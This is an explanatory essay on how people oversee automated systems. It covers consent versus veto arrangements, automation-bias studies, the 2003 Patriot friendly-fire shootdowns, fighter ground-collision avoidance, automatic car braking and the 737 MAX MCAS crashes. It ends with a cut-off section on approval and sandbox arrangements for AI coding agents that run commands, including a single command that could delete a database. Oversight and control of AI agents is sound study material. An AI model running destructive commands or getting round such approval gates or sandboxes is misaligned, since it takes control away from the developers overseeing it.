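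In the same survey, 78.2% of the pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point. Surprises are worse when the machine acts unless the pilot objects, because it may have finished by the time the pilot works out what it is doing. Many pilots also found automation too easy to override, too hard to override, or both.

These opinions don't show which arrangement works better. *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies* (Liu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013) compared consent with exception in an unmanned-aircraft simulator, using pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither. It found no significant difference in performance, workload or awareness of the situation. The two may still not be equally good, since an experiment can miss a real difference. The choice should matter most when the machine is wrong and time is short,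 and an average over a whole mission can hide those moments.

### Too early or too late

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting pilots choose their own routes, an idea known in the United States as free flight. Pilots would also take more responsibility for staying clear of other aircraft, and controllers would become traffic managers who stepped in only when something went wrong. Although pilots rather than a machine would act by default, the controllers would be in the same position as someone supervising automation by exception.

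No such system existed yet, so Dekker and Woods invented incidents that might happen in one. They gathered four working controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot around a static radar picture and gave them mock pages from future handbooks. In the incident they describe most fully, two streams of traffic cross and one aircraft loses its radio. Its altitude reports also fail, just after it starts to climb. Nobody knows how high it is, or whether it will land nearby or continue to its home base.

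The controllers considered four interventions, each weaker than the one before:

- They could take direct control of all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. Colleagues objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might use twice the space needed.
- They could leave the crews free but require them to announce every manoeuvre. That would flood the controller with messages at the worst moment.
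- They could take control of only the nearest aircraft. But they couldn't predict what the aircraft behind would do, and one controller thought that mixing the two groups could make things worse.
- They could broadcast a warning, but they had little to put in it, because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going.

They agreed on none of these. One controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the incoming crews would see the aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance displays.

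Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Early on, the controller can't tell which aircraft the problem will affect, so any intervention has to cover many of them. This uses up airspace and is hard to justify to pilots who can see nothing wrong. Waiting shows which aircraft are in danger, but by then the controller may be able to do little, because those few aircraft need detailed orders in very little time while others nearby still fly as they like.

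A computer alarm doesn't remove the problem, since someone has to choose the threshold. A high threshold means the controller takes over in the middle of a deteriorating situation, while a low one sets off the alarm before anyone can tell whether it matters. Dekker and Woods also distinguish an anomaly from an exception. Two aircraft converging is an anomaly, but it is an exception only if their crews aren't dealing with it. A computer can measure the distance between two aircraft far more easily than it can judge whether the crews are coping.

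Experience may not help much either. After a close call, controllers tend to step in earlier. But when an early intervention goes well, they can't tell whether it was necessary, so they may gradually go back to waiting. Any veto has this drawback, because cancelling an action prevents people from seeing what it would have done.

The experiment was exploratory and involved only six people, so it can't show how often the dilemma would arise. But even without a hard time limit, the participants couldn't settle on an intervention. Dekker and Woods recommend automation that reports its growing difficulty before it reaches its limits, so that the supervisor can ask questions and join in gradually. That would bring management by exception closer to partnership.

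### Why taking over is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the wider problem in 1983 as the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate, which are often the hardest. They also ask people to watch for failures, which people do badly when failures are rare. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has to take over may be less able than before, just when the task demands more skill than usual. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

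Operators also need situation awareness, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) defines, following Mica Endsley, as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the radio failure, the controllers could see the aircraft on the display and understood that its radio had failed, but couldn't project its path. An operator who has been controlling a process by hand picks up much of this awareness while doing so, but one who has only been monitoring may have to build it from nothing.

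### Better on ordinary days, worse after a fault

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues tested this trade-off at Idaho National Laboratory in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (2015). Each participant ran a simulated chemical plant at four levels of automation. At the manual level, participants did everything themselves. At the intermediate level, the automation suggested actions and carried out the ones participants chose. At the adaptable level, participants decided which groups of processes to hand over to the automation. At the automatic level, the automation ran the whole plant and participants intervened only if it failed.

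The table shows the average number of seconds the plant spent outside its proper range in the minute after an ordinary change in demand and in the minute after a pump fault.

| Level | After an ordinary change | After a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 |

The ranking reverses completely. Le Blanc and colleagues designed the faults so that only a person could deal with them. A participant whose pump was on automatic had to switch it to manual before adjusting it, which accounts for some of the delay.

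Loss of situation awareness is the usual explanation for the rest, but the experiment gives it little support. The researchers sometimes froze the screen and asked participants what had happened in the previous three minutes. Participants scored 5.81 out of 6 at the manual level and 5.73 at the automatic level. Either the questions were too easy to reveal a loss of awareness, or something else slowed people down.

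Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common faults are. Compared with manual control, full automation shortened the time out of range by 7.0 seconds after an ordinary change and lengthened it by 10.9 seconds after a fault. If every second out of range is equally bad, manual control is better only when faults make up more than 39% of events. They made up half of the events in the experiment, far more than in a working plant. If they made up 1%, a second out of range after a fault would have to be about 64 times as harmful as an ordinary one for manual control to be better. Such a difference in harm is unlikely for most chemical mixing, but quite possible for a weapon.

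### When the machine gives wrong advice

Automation can also fail by giving a confident wrong answer. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students look after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule and repair its faults. One group of 14 worked without help. The second group's aid diagnosed each fault, and the third group's also listed the necessary repairs. The fourth group's aid carried out the whole repair once the participant approved its diagnosis and plan, which is management by consent.

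While the aids were right, participants who had one diagnosed about 100% of faults correctly, compared with 91% for those without one. The consent group was the fastest, at 20.9 seconds per fault, against about 28 seconds for the other two groups with aids.

Then each aid gave one wrong diagnosis. Six of the 14 participants with the diagnosis-only aid followed it, as did seven with the aid that listed repairs and five in the consent group. The differences between these three groups are too small to mean much. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The researchers had warned participants that the aids were not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. The aid in the consent group could not act without the participant's approval, but more than a third of that group approved a repair for the wrong fault.

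Seven of the 18 people who followed the wrong advice didn't bother to check it. The other 11 opened every reading they needed to expose the mistake, but they spent no longer on each one than usual, whereas participants who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. An audit log showing that a person opened the right screens is therefore poor evidence that they checked the advice.

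Other experiments that Manzey and colleagues review show a similar pattern. Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the wings or tail. The pilots made more correct decisions when the aid was right, but did worse than pilots with no aid when it was wrong, even though they could feel the aircraft behaving differently from what the aid implied. An aid that recommended a response did more harm than one that only reported where the ice was. Rovira and colleagues found similar results for command-and-control decisions. In the life-support experiment, however, the diagnosis-only aid misled as many people as the others did, so having the machine inform people without advising them may not prevent the harm.

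Seeing the aid fail seems to help. In two studies by Bahner and colleagues, also with a simulated life-support system, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one study and 75% in the other. Those who had never seen the aid fail in training relied on it more. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected people more strongly than a run of correct advice.

One experiment in their review comes close to comparing advice with a veto. Lorenz and colleagues gave some participants an aid that recommended repairs and others an aid that carried them out unless the participant objected. The veto group coped better when the automation later broke down completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the veto came with a fixed waiting period, so the groups were under different time pressure, and practice also affected the results.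 The experiment still gives reason to doubt that people always check less when the machine can act without them.

### Patriot: consent and exception on one switch

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that uses radar to track aircraft and missiles and fires interceptor missiles at them. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on it for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system doesn't fire unless an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Changing from semi-automatic to automatic therefore moves the crew from management by consent to management by exception. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile after launch.

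Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and in a nuclear war the harm from not firing would have been enormous. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among ordinary air traffic, where the radar can more easily mistake one thing for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using automatic mode.

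That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews faced Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, such engagements are too fast and complex for a person to take part in each step. Crews switched to automatic mode, and the Army was pleased with the results despite some reported near misses with friendly aircraft. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that Patriot missile defence batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, destroying eight and probably the ninth. None of the missiles did any damage. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

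Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and the batteries mistakenly shot down roughly one in 20,000. But two of the batteries' 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. That share was high because real targets were so rare, as with needless recalls in breast screening. There were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

### A minute to decide

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

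The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) says the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay and couldn't see the wider air picture. The Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit didn't display.

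It isn't clear that this was a failure of oversight by exception. The Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to launch, which sounds like oversight by consent, while Hawley attributes both shootdowns to reliance on automatic mode. If the crew did approve the shot, then requiring human approval also failed to prevent a shootdown.

### An order to get ready

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so a battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

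On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. According to Hawley, it was a false track caused by radar interference. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a missile, detected a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier.

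The official summary differs. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and that the command centre ordered two launches. Each group's report made the other groups more confident. In this version, three groups agreed on a target and were all wrong, just as two radiologists can both miss the same faint tumour.

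In Hawley's version, the new gate failed because it controlled the launchers rather than the decision to fire at a particular target. Someone could open it for another reason without realising that this amounted to approving a shot. The two safeguards each made sense separately, but together they created a default that the officer either didn't know or had forgotten.

On paper, people could have prevented both shootdowns. In practice, their options were much narrower.

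| What people could formally do | What stood in the way |
|---|---|
| Hold fire on the Tornado | About one minute, an apparent missile heading for them, and training to engage early |
| Ask headquarters about the Tornado | No direct link, only a radio relay through another battery |
| Leave the launchers on standby | An officer who apparently didn't realise that "ready" meant "fire" |
| Abort the missile fired at the F/A-18 | Very little time, and no obvious reason to doubt the target |

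An Army board of inquiry thought the battalion officer had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, and doubts the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command had also concluded that the crew in the earlier incident acted within existing procedures and rules of engagement. If a crew can follow every rule and still shoot down a friendly aircraft, punishing the operators won't do much to prevent another such shootdown.

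### What the reviews blamed and what changed

The reviews mostly blamed the system the crews worked in. The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. It also criticised the rules of engagement, the crew's isolation, missing identification codes and the routes given to returning aircraft.

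The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air defence units lacked a common picture of the sky. Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not skies full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control, which would require new displays, software and training.

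An Army briefing reached a similar conclusion within months of the invasion. It advised operating the batteries manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Here, "autonomous" probably refers to a battery working without contact with headquarters, like the one that shot down the Tornado, rather than to the software.

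The most drastic change came right after the F/A-18 incident. The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing even in self-defence unless it specifically authorised the shot. This was management by consent, with approval from outside the battery. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of use. It caused no disaster, because Iraq had no more missiles to fire. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

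The Army also added oversight to the chain of command, included similar incidents in training, and taught crews how to question the system's identification of a target. But it didn't lengthen training substantially, and in later tests crews still made the same kind of error when events didn't follow the script. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and changing the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. These measures would have reduced the danger whichever mode the battery was in.

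The general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode. He doesn't oppose automatic operation, because distrusting the machine can also kill people. If many missiles arrive at once, a crew that insists on checking each one may let some through.

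Crews used automatic mode against the fastest targets, so differences between the two modes' records would mostly reflect differences between the targets. The events of 2003 therefore don't show that consent is safer than exception. They do show that the right to object is of little use to someone who has a minute to decide, one source of information and no training in when to doubt it.

### What "human control" of a weapon means in late 2026

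US policy has long required "positive human control" over automated air defences, but Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined it. In his experience, officials were satisfied as long as someone was sitting at the console.

Governments haven't settled the question since. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva on the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons failed to authorise negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few powers, including the United States and Russia, were able to block a treaty. A group of experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding.

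The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover such weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

UN guidance, as Jurist summarises it, defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A Patriot battery in automatic mode is hard to classify because it can do all three without a person, but its crew is supposed to intervene if something looks wrong. It counts as autonomous if the definition concerns what the weapon can do alone, but may not if the definition also considers what the crew can stop.

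The American and Chinese leaders also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported that month, though no written statement released after the talks included this. In China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke reported in December, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Either phrase could describe an operator who must authorise every shot, an operator who has a minute to stop it, or a commander who switched the battery to automatic that morning and then stopped monitoring it.

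## Collision avoidance: machines that act when a threshold is crossed

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. A pilot diving towards a hillside, or a driver about to hit the car ahead, may have only a second or two, and may be unconscious or looking away. An approval gate or a veto is no use to someone who can't respond in time. Designers therefore make the machine act as soon as its measurements cross a threshold that people chose beforehand.

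Most of these systems usually follow a fixed rule about speed, distance and time to decide when to brake or pull up, so they are not AI in the modern sense, although some cars use machine learning to recognise pedestrians. These systems have run for years on hundreds of aircraft and millions of cars, so there is much better evidence about how well they work than about triggers in newer AI systems.

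### How a fighter jet avoids the ground

Pilots sometimes fly a perfectly sound aircraft into the ground, because they have lost their sense of which way is up or have blacked out in a hard turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The US Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin spent about three decades developing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how it works:

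1. The navigation system places the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer predicts the aircraft's path, using a model of how it would move in a hard recovery.
3. It works out a profile of the nearby ground from the map.
4. It compares the path with the profile, leaving a margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the model.
5. If the two touch, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as usual. It gives control back once the aircraft is clear.

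The pilot can override a recovery, and can also switch the whole system off.

Choosing the moment to act was difficult. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and they gave so many needless warnings that some pilots turned them off. Their designers had used the aircraft's height above the ground to judge whether a warning was premature, whereas the Auto GCAS team used time. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. An automatic recovery seemed premature to them if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still work. The team calls this interval the nuisance budget, and all errors in the map, sensors and model must fit within it. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers about 390 metres in that time.

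Waiting this long avoids much of the double bind that Dekker and Woods found among air traffic controllers. When a jet first dives, the computer can't distinguish a pilot attacking a target from one who is unconscious. A second or so before the last chance to recover, it no longer has to, because hardly any pilot would deliberately wait that long to pull up. A person taking over would have to act earlier.

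*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) gives the three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because a system that damages aircraft or keeps interrupting missions won't stay switched on, and then it can't prevent any collisions.

Pilots get some notice of a recovery, because two arrows on the display in front of them move toward each other as it approaches. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would, or come to believe that the system will always save them.

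Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers which of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation was the highest they would accept for Auto GCAS. Level 7, at which the machine acts and then informs the person, was the choice of 80% of the engineers and, in a companion study, 65% of test pilots. The airline pilots in the earlier survey strongly preferred automation that waits for approval, but they were not considering a system designed for pilots who might be unconscious.

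### Aircraft saved and needless activations

In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot blacked out during a practice fight. The collision avoidance system rolled the jet upright and raised its nose with a few thousand feet to spare. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, the student remembers "just waking up and hearing 'recover.'"

The latest count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved, which the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave at a conference, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). It may be out of date, because the same figures appear in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, which still describes a June 2019 rollout as a plan. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the government's count as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

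To count saves, someone has to judge what would have happened without the system. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious, and harder when a distracted pilot might have looked up in time. Niedober and colleagues report that, before the system entered service, a Pentagon safety study in 2005–06 found that warning systems had not changed the rate of these crashes in fighters, although they had greatly reduced similar crashes in aviation more widely. A warning only helps a pilot who is awake and correctly oriented, and fighter pilots about to hit the ground are often unconscious or disoriented.

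There is less evidence about needless activations. According to Air Combat Command, flight testing that ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. That is about 16 recoveries per flight, so the crews must have provoked most of them deliberately. The tests are good evidence that the manoeuvre works, but they don't show how often it would start needlessly in ordinary flying. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes how the last test flight checked for this by flying low among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada. Engineers have since adjusted the predictions and safety margins to reduce needless activations further. But Lockheed Martin doesn't give a count of them alongside its count of saves, so it isn't possible to work out what share of recoveries were necessary.

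Air forces evidently think the trade-off is worthwhile. Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s, and the US Navy plans to fit it to two of its jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### Cars that warn and cars that also brake

Cars allow a better comparison because manufacturers have sold some that only warn the driver of a collision and others that also brake by themselves. The largest study comes from a partnership between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It matched vehicle equipment records with police crash reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes* reports that automatic braking reduced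 rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in those from 2021–2023.

The partnership's earlier study, which used 12 million crashes from 13 states, distinguished between the two kinds of system. Autoblog's *Automatic emergency braking prevents rear end crashes two studies* (2022) gives these reductions relative to cars with neither system.

| Equipment | Rear-end crashes | Rear-end crashes with injuries |
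|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 16% fewer | 19% fewer |
| Warning and automatic braking | 49% fewer | 53% fewer |

Of every 1,000 rear-end crashes that would happen without collision warnings or automatic braking, 840 would still happen with warnings alone and 510 with both. Adding automatic braking therefore seems to prevent about 39% of the crashes that warnings alone don't. This is probably the clearest evidence that a machine should sometimes act without waiting for a person, because both kinds of car warn the driver but only one brakes if the driver doesn't.

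The study wasn't a randomised trial, however, so the cars with only a warning may be different models with different drivers. It also classified crashes by the equipment on the striking vehicle (Taipei Times, 2022). If a car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, the crash doesn't count against the car that braked, so the 49% isn't the net effect on all rear-end crashes.

In large trucks, however, warnings were associated with a larger reduction in crashes than automatic braking. Lockridge (2023) reports in *Proposed Rule Would Require Automatic Emergency Braking, Stability Control* that a 2020 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found 22% fewer crashes among trucks with a warning and 12% fewer among those with automatic braking. Differences between the trucks or their drivers might explain this, but it is a reason not to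 assume that adding a trigger always helps. The IIHS also found that automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 43% in pickups, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic brakes cut crashes studies say*.

### Why most activations can be false

Even a very accurate trigger can be wrong most of the times it fires if danger is rare. For example, if danger occurs once in 100,000 moments, a trigger that catches 99% of dangers and fires falsely in 0.1% of safe moments will produce about 100 false alarms for every danger it catches.

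In 10 million moments there are 100 dangers, and the trigger catches 99 of them. It also fires falsely in 0.1% of the 9,999,900 safe moments, or about 10,000 times. Only 99 of its roughly 10,099 firings, about 1%, are justified. The same effect occurred in the Patriot engagements of 2003.

Designers can make the trigger fire less readily, but then it misses more dangers. The table compares the original threshold with two stricter ones, using invented accuracy figures.

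| Threshold | Dangers caught (of 100) | False firings | Firings that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: catches 99%, false in 0.1% of safe moments | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Stricter: catches 95%, false in 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Strictest: catches 80%, false in 0.001% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

Moving from the original threshold to the stricter one avoids 9,000 false firings but misses four more dangers, or 2,250 false firings avoided for each extra miss. That is worthwhile if a miss is less than 2,250 times as bad as a false firing. The next step avoids only 60 false firings for each extra miss, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 60 times as bad. The strictest threshold therefore isn't necessarily the best, even though it has the highest share of justified firings.

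If a false firing only jolts the pilot and a miss is fatal, the original threshold may be the right choice even though 99% of its firings are needless, but only if pilots leave the system on. Suppose the original threshold annoys some pilots into switching the system off, while nobody minds the stricter one. If the system is off for more than about 4% of dangers, the original threshold catches fewer than 95 of the 100, and the stricter one saves more lives. This is the reason for ranking "do not impede" above "avoid collision".

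A designer can also reduce the harm of each false firing. False alerts in PRAIM could be fairly frequent because each one only prompted a radiologist to look again, and some automated checks on software agents can pause a command rather than cancel it. But a car that brakes hard at 60 mph for no reason immediately puts the people behind it at risk.

### The US braking rule

In May 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a rule requiring automatic braking in new cars and light trucks, but no carmaker has to comply yet. By NHTSA's estimate, full compliance would mean at least 360 fewer deaths and over 24,000 fewer injuries each year. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent,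 at speeds up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian.

Most carmakers have until September 2029 to meet NHTSA's automatic emergency braking mandate, but on 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The agency explains in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 models did not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light in early tests. It is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. CarExpert's *Yes this safety tech has really reduced car crashes* mentions reports of "phantom" braking in some models, but complaints alone can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many needless activations drivers don't report.

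High speeds make the threshold harder to set. On a dry road, a car braking at 0.8 g needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 49 metres from 62 mph. To avoid a stationary car, it must start braking about 0.7 seconds before impact at 25 mph and 1.8 seconds before at 62 mph. At the higher speed, the driver still has more time to steer round the obstacle when the car has to brake, so the car will probably brake needlessly more often.

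That may be part of why carmakers object. Their trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and its president had predicted that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that safety campaigners call the proposed delay unnecessary and dangerous.

Most new cars have some form of automatic braking anyway. Twenty carmakers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it to at least 95% of their light vehicles, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). But the pledge is much easier to meet than the rule. A car can qualify by slowing by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, which would not necessarily prevent a crash.

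### The Boeing 737 MAX

A trigger also contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). During manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

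On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave readings about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain brought it back up with a switch on the control wheel. MCAS could push down again five seconds after a pilot released the switch, and it did so more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

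At the same time, the faulty sensor made the captain's control column shake, as it does when an aircraft is about to stall, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had met the same fault and dealt with it by switching off the motor that moves the tail. But they left important details out of their fault report, so the next crew didn't know what they were facing.

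On 10 March 2019, a wrong sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew switched off the motor that moves the tail, as Boeing had instructed after the first accident, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that it played a part, but thought the Ethiopian report gave too little weight to how the crew had flown the aircraft.

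Boeing had relied on pilots to correct a false activation. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US board found that the company's simulator tests of this situation had left out the other alerts that a failed sensor would cause. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee describes a Boeing test pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, while regulators' guidance assumed a response within four seconds. In principle, the crew could stop MCAS with two switches, but they first had to work out that MCAS, or something like it, was the problem.

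| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the accidents |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A predicted path that touches the mapped terrain, with a margin for errors | One angle sensor |
| What a false activation does | Pulls the aircraft up | Pushes the nose down |
| What happens next | Pilot gets control back once clear | It can activate again five seconds after the pilot stops correcting |
| What pilots know about it | A briefing, and arrows showing that it is about to act | Nothing in the manual |
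| How designers tested pilots' reactions | Flights to find out when pilots would consider a recovery premature | Simulations without the alerts from a failed sensor |

The two systems do different jobs, so the comparison can't show how much each of these differences mattered. But the direction of a false activation must have mattered a great deal, because an unnecessary pull-up can spoil a mission, while an unnecessary push towards the ground soon after take-off leaves very little room for error.

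MCAS also shows a weakness in the base-rate arithmetic above, which treated each moment as independent. A false activation from a broken sensor is likely to happen again seconds later, because the sensor is still broken. The average rate of false activations across all aircraft can therefore be low even when the crew of an aircraft with the fault faces several in a row.

When the US Federal Aviation Administration let the MAX return to service in November 2020, it required changes on each of these points. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, activates only once each time the nose gets too high, and can't push the nose down harder than pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column. Pilots also have to train for it in a simulator.

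### Who controls a trigger

A trigger moves authority from the person in the seat to the people who design and regulate the system, who may or may not have consulted that person. Critics of automatic systems sometimes argue that triggers remove human authority, and this is often true during a single event. An unconscious pilot can't cancel a recovery, and a driver may feel the brakes before seeing the obstacle. But people still decide beforehand what will set off the machine. For Auto GCAS, test pilots effectively chose the 1.5 seconds themselves. Drivers have little say in a car's braking threshold, which the manufacturer chooses within whatever standard the regulator sets.

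The changes to MCAS after the two crashes were correction in advance in Baum and Laux's sense, and they protect only later flights.

Some triggers also leave room for a veto. On 20 December 2025, a small passenger aircraft over Colorado lost cabin pressure. Its Autoland system, which can land the aircraft without a pilot, switched itself on when the cabin air became too thin. The trigger is meant for cases where thin air has made the pilots pass out, but the two pilots on board had put on oxygen masks and were still conscious. They could have taken over but let the system land the aircraft, citing "conservative judgement", according to AIN (2026).

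The 737 MAX crews also had a way to stop the machine, but they had far less time and information to do so. Only people at Boeing could change the trigger itself. Boeing told pilots about MCAS within two weeks of the Lion Air crash and began rewriting the software, but the new version wasn't ready when Flight 302 took off 19 weeks after that crash.

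## Coding agents: approving each command or setting limits in advance

A coding agent changes software and runs commands on a developer's behalf. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes it as a loop in which a language model proposes an action, a surrounding program called a harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. Most actions, such as running the project's tests, are harmless, but a single command can delete a database.

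Coding agents have spread quickly. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31% of developers said they used them, and 59% said so in a smaller follow-up in April 2026 (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

Unlike a diving aircraft, a coding agent can wait indefinitely for a person to respond, so time pressure doesn't dictate who should approve its commands. Developers can also run the same agent on the same task under several oversight arrangements. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes four for Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

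| Arrangement | An ordinary command | A dangerous command | If the developer is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every command | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | Work stops |
| Sandbox | Runs in a closed-off area | Can damage only what is in that area | Work continues |
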